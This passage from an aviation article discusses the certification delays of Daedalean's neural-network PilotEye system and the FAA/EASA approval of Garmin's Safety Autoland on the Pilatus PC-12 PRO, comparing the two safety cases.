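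Destinus's purchase of Daedalean cannot be the main cause of PilotEye's earlier delay, because Avidyne had applied for certification 44 months before Destinus announced the purchase. Unsettled standards and the difficulty of producing evidence better explain the delay up to that point. The two are hard to separate, since a company cannot finish collecting evidence until it knows what the regulators will accept. Weapons do not need an FAA or EASA certificate, so Daedalean's engineers could now produce something Destinus can sell without finishing PilotEye. A shift towards military work could explain a lack of progress in 2026, but no public statement confirms one.

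### An automatic landing system with a certificate

In September 2026, while PilotEye's permission to display traffic was still pending, Pilatus announced that the FAA and EASA had certified Safety Autoland on its PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop with Garmin avionics. The system lands the aircraft with no pilot at the controls if the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically when it detects that the pilot is inactive.

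According to AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, the system then chooses an airport, taking account of weather, terrain and fuel, and plans a route. It can communicate with air traffic control and alert emergency services. After landing, it stops the aircraft and shuts down the engine.

Garmin's Autoland uses satellite navigation to find the runway, so it does not have to recognise one in an image. Engineers can describe how satellite position errors behave, receivers can check signals against each other, and developers can trace conventional guidance software to its requirements. A wrong runway coordinate is still dangerous, but reviewers can look it up and correct it, which they cannot do with the part of a neural network that confuses a taxiway with a runway.

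The emergency role also makes the safety case easier. As with DragonFly, an imperfect automatic landing is better than none, provided the system starts only when someone needs it. This argument does not apply to a guidance display for everyday use, because the pilot can already land without it.

Even so, Autoland's approval took time. The FAA and EASA approved the PC-12 PRO in 2025, and Pilatus delivered aircraft that year with Autoland installed but not yet certified. The last certification flights demonstrated the full sequence from activation to engine shutdown. Such flights cannot establish a failure rate, so that part of the safety case has to come from analysis of the equipment and assurance of the software.

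Autoland still has the weaknesses of satellite navigation, which a camera could check, as in C2Land. With no pilot to judge a disagreement between the two, the software would have to decide whether to continue or fly to another airport. If the camera missed a satellite error, the aircraft would be no worse off than with today's system. But a false alarm could send it away from a good runway with an incapacitated pilot and limited fuel, so using the camera even as a check would require evidence about the network's error rate.
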